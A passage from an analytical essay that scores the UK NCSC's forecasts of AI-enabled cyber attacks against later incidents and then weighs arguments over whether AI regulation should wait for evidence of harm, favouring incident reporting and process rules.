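NCSC was also too confident that attackers would need good data to train AI for sophisticated work. The espionage group used a commercial coding agent instead. According to Anthropic, a few months after the forecast period ended, one French-speaking activist used stolen access keys for AI services to get into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 political and media targets. NCSC had partly allowed for this, because it thought there was a realistic possibility that expertise and data would matter less as better models spread, and it had assumed no major breakthrough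 in AI.

The forecast for exploits and malware is hard to score because it is inconsistent. In its table, AI helps novices more than organised criminals, but according to its text, any gain would be limited and would go only to attackers who were already capable.

In May 2025, NCSC moved vulnerability research and exploits to the top of its concerns in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which was a good correction. NCSC also judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. Eighteen months later, Google reported exploit_agent, which ran without human involvement at any stage. NCSC could argue that a noisy campaign from an unprotected server was not "advanced", so the forecast has not clearly failed, but it now looks much less likely to hold.

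NCSC predicted well how attackers would use AI in 2024 but underestimated what they would do with agents in 2025. Like Rohlf, it judged the models available at the time more accurately than later ones.

### Should restrictions wait for proof of harm?

People who agree on the facts in the table can still disagree about what governments should have done. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects arguments for requiring strong evidence before governments act. California Governor Gavin Newsom called for an approach "based on empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand what risk AI adds beyond that of other computer systems. A group of 17 researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, argued more narrowly that policies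 that are hard to reverse should meet a high standard of evidence.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster before it happens. They also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation.

Their main proposal distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI (such as a ban on releasing a certain model), from process rules, which govern how developers work (such as requirements to register models, assess risks or report incidents). Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce the missing evidence.

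This is the strongest part of their case, and the incident record supports it. By their count, the European Union was the only one of seven major jurisdictions with a full requirement to report serious incidents in February 2025. Much of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from companies that chose to publish it.

Their argument about costs is less convincing. They call the downside of requiring a company to register a model "practically negligible". That may be true of registration, but their 15 proposals also include outside risk assessments and continuing reports on a model's effects. Large companies had already promised to do some of this work, but a small developer might find it expensive.

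Critics of Bommasani's group also object that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to industry. Those five should have disclosed their ties, but having them doesn't make the group's argument wrong, any more than Anthropic's interest in publicity made Mythos harmless. The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests, since Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting and monitoring.

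The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. The report doesn't recommend a particular policy.

The table includes examples of the risks of both waiting for proof and acting without it. Proof that agents could carry out real intrusions came two months after the laboratory result, and by then there were 17 victims. A government that waited for that proof would have had no time to prepare. But strict limits imposed on drug-design software in 2022 could have slowed medical research for nearly five years without preventing any known attack.

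Waiting for proof is hardest to defend for biological weapons. When attempts are rare, a lack of reported misuse is weak evidence of safety, and the first clear proof could be an epidemic. Researchers may also be unable to provide direct proof in advance, because the government demanding it may not allow the necessary experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a realistic study of how AI helps with weapons might break national security laws or the treaties that ban such weapons, so scientists often test harmless substitutes.

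Reporting seems easier to agree on than restrictions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, urged governments to set up ways for leading developers to report evidence about risks. Such reports would help settle disputes about hacking, where there are many cases, but would help less with chemical and biological weapons, where governments may have to decide on restrictions before there is a case to report.
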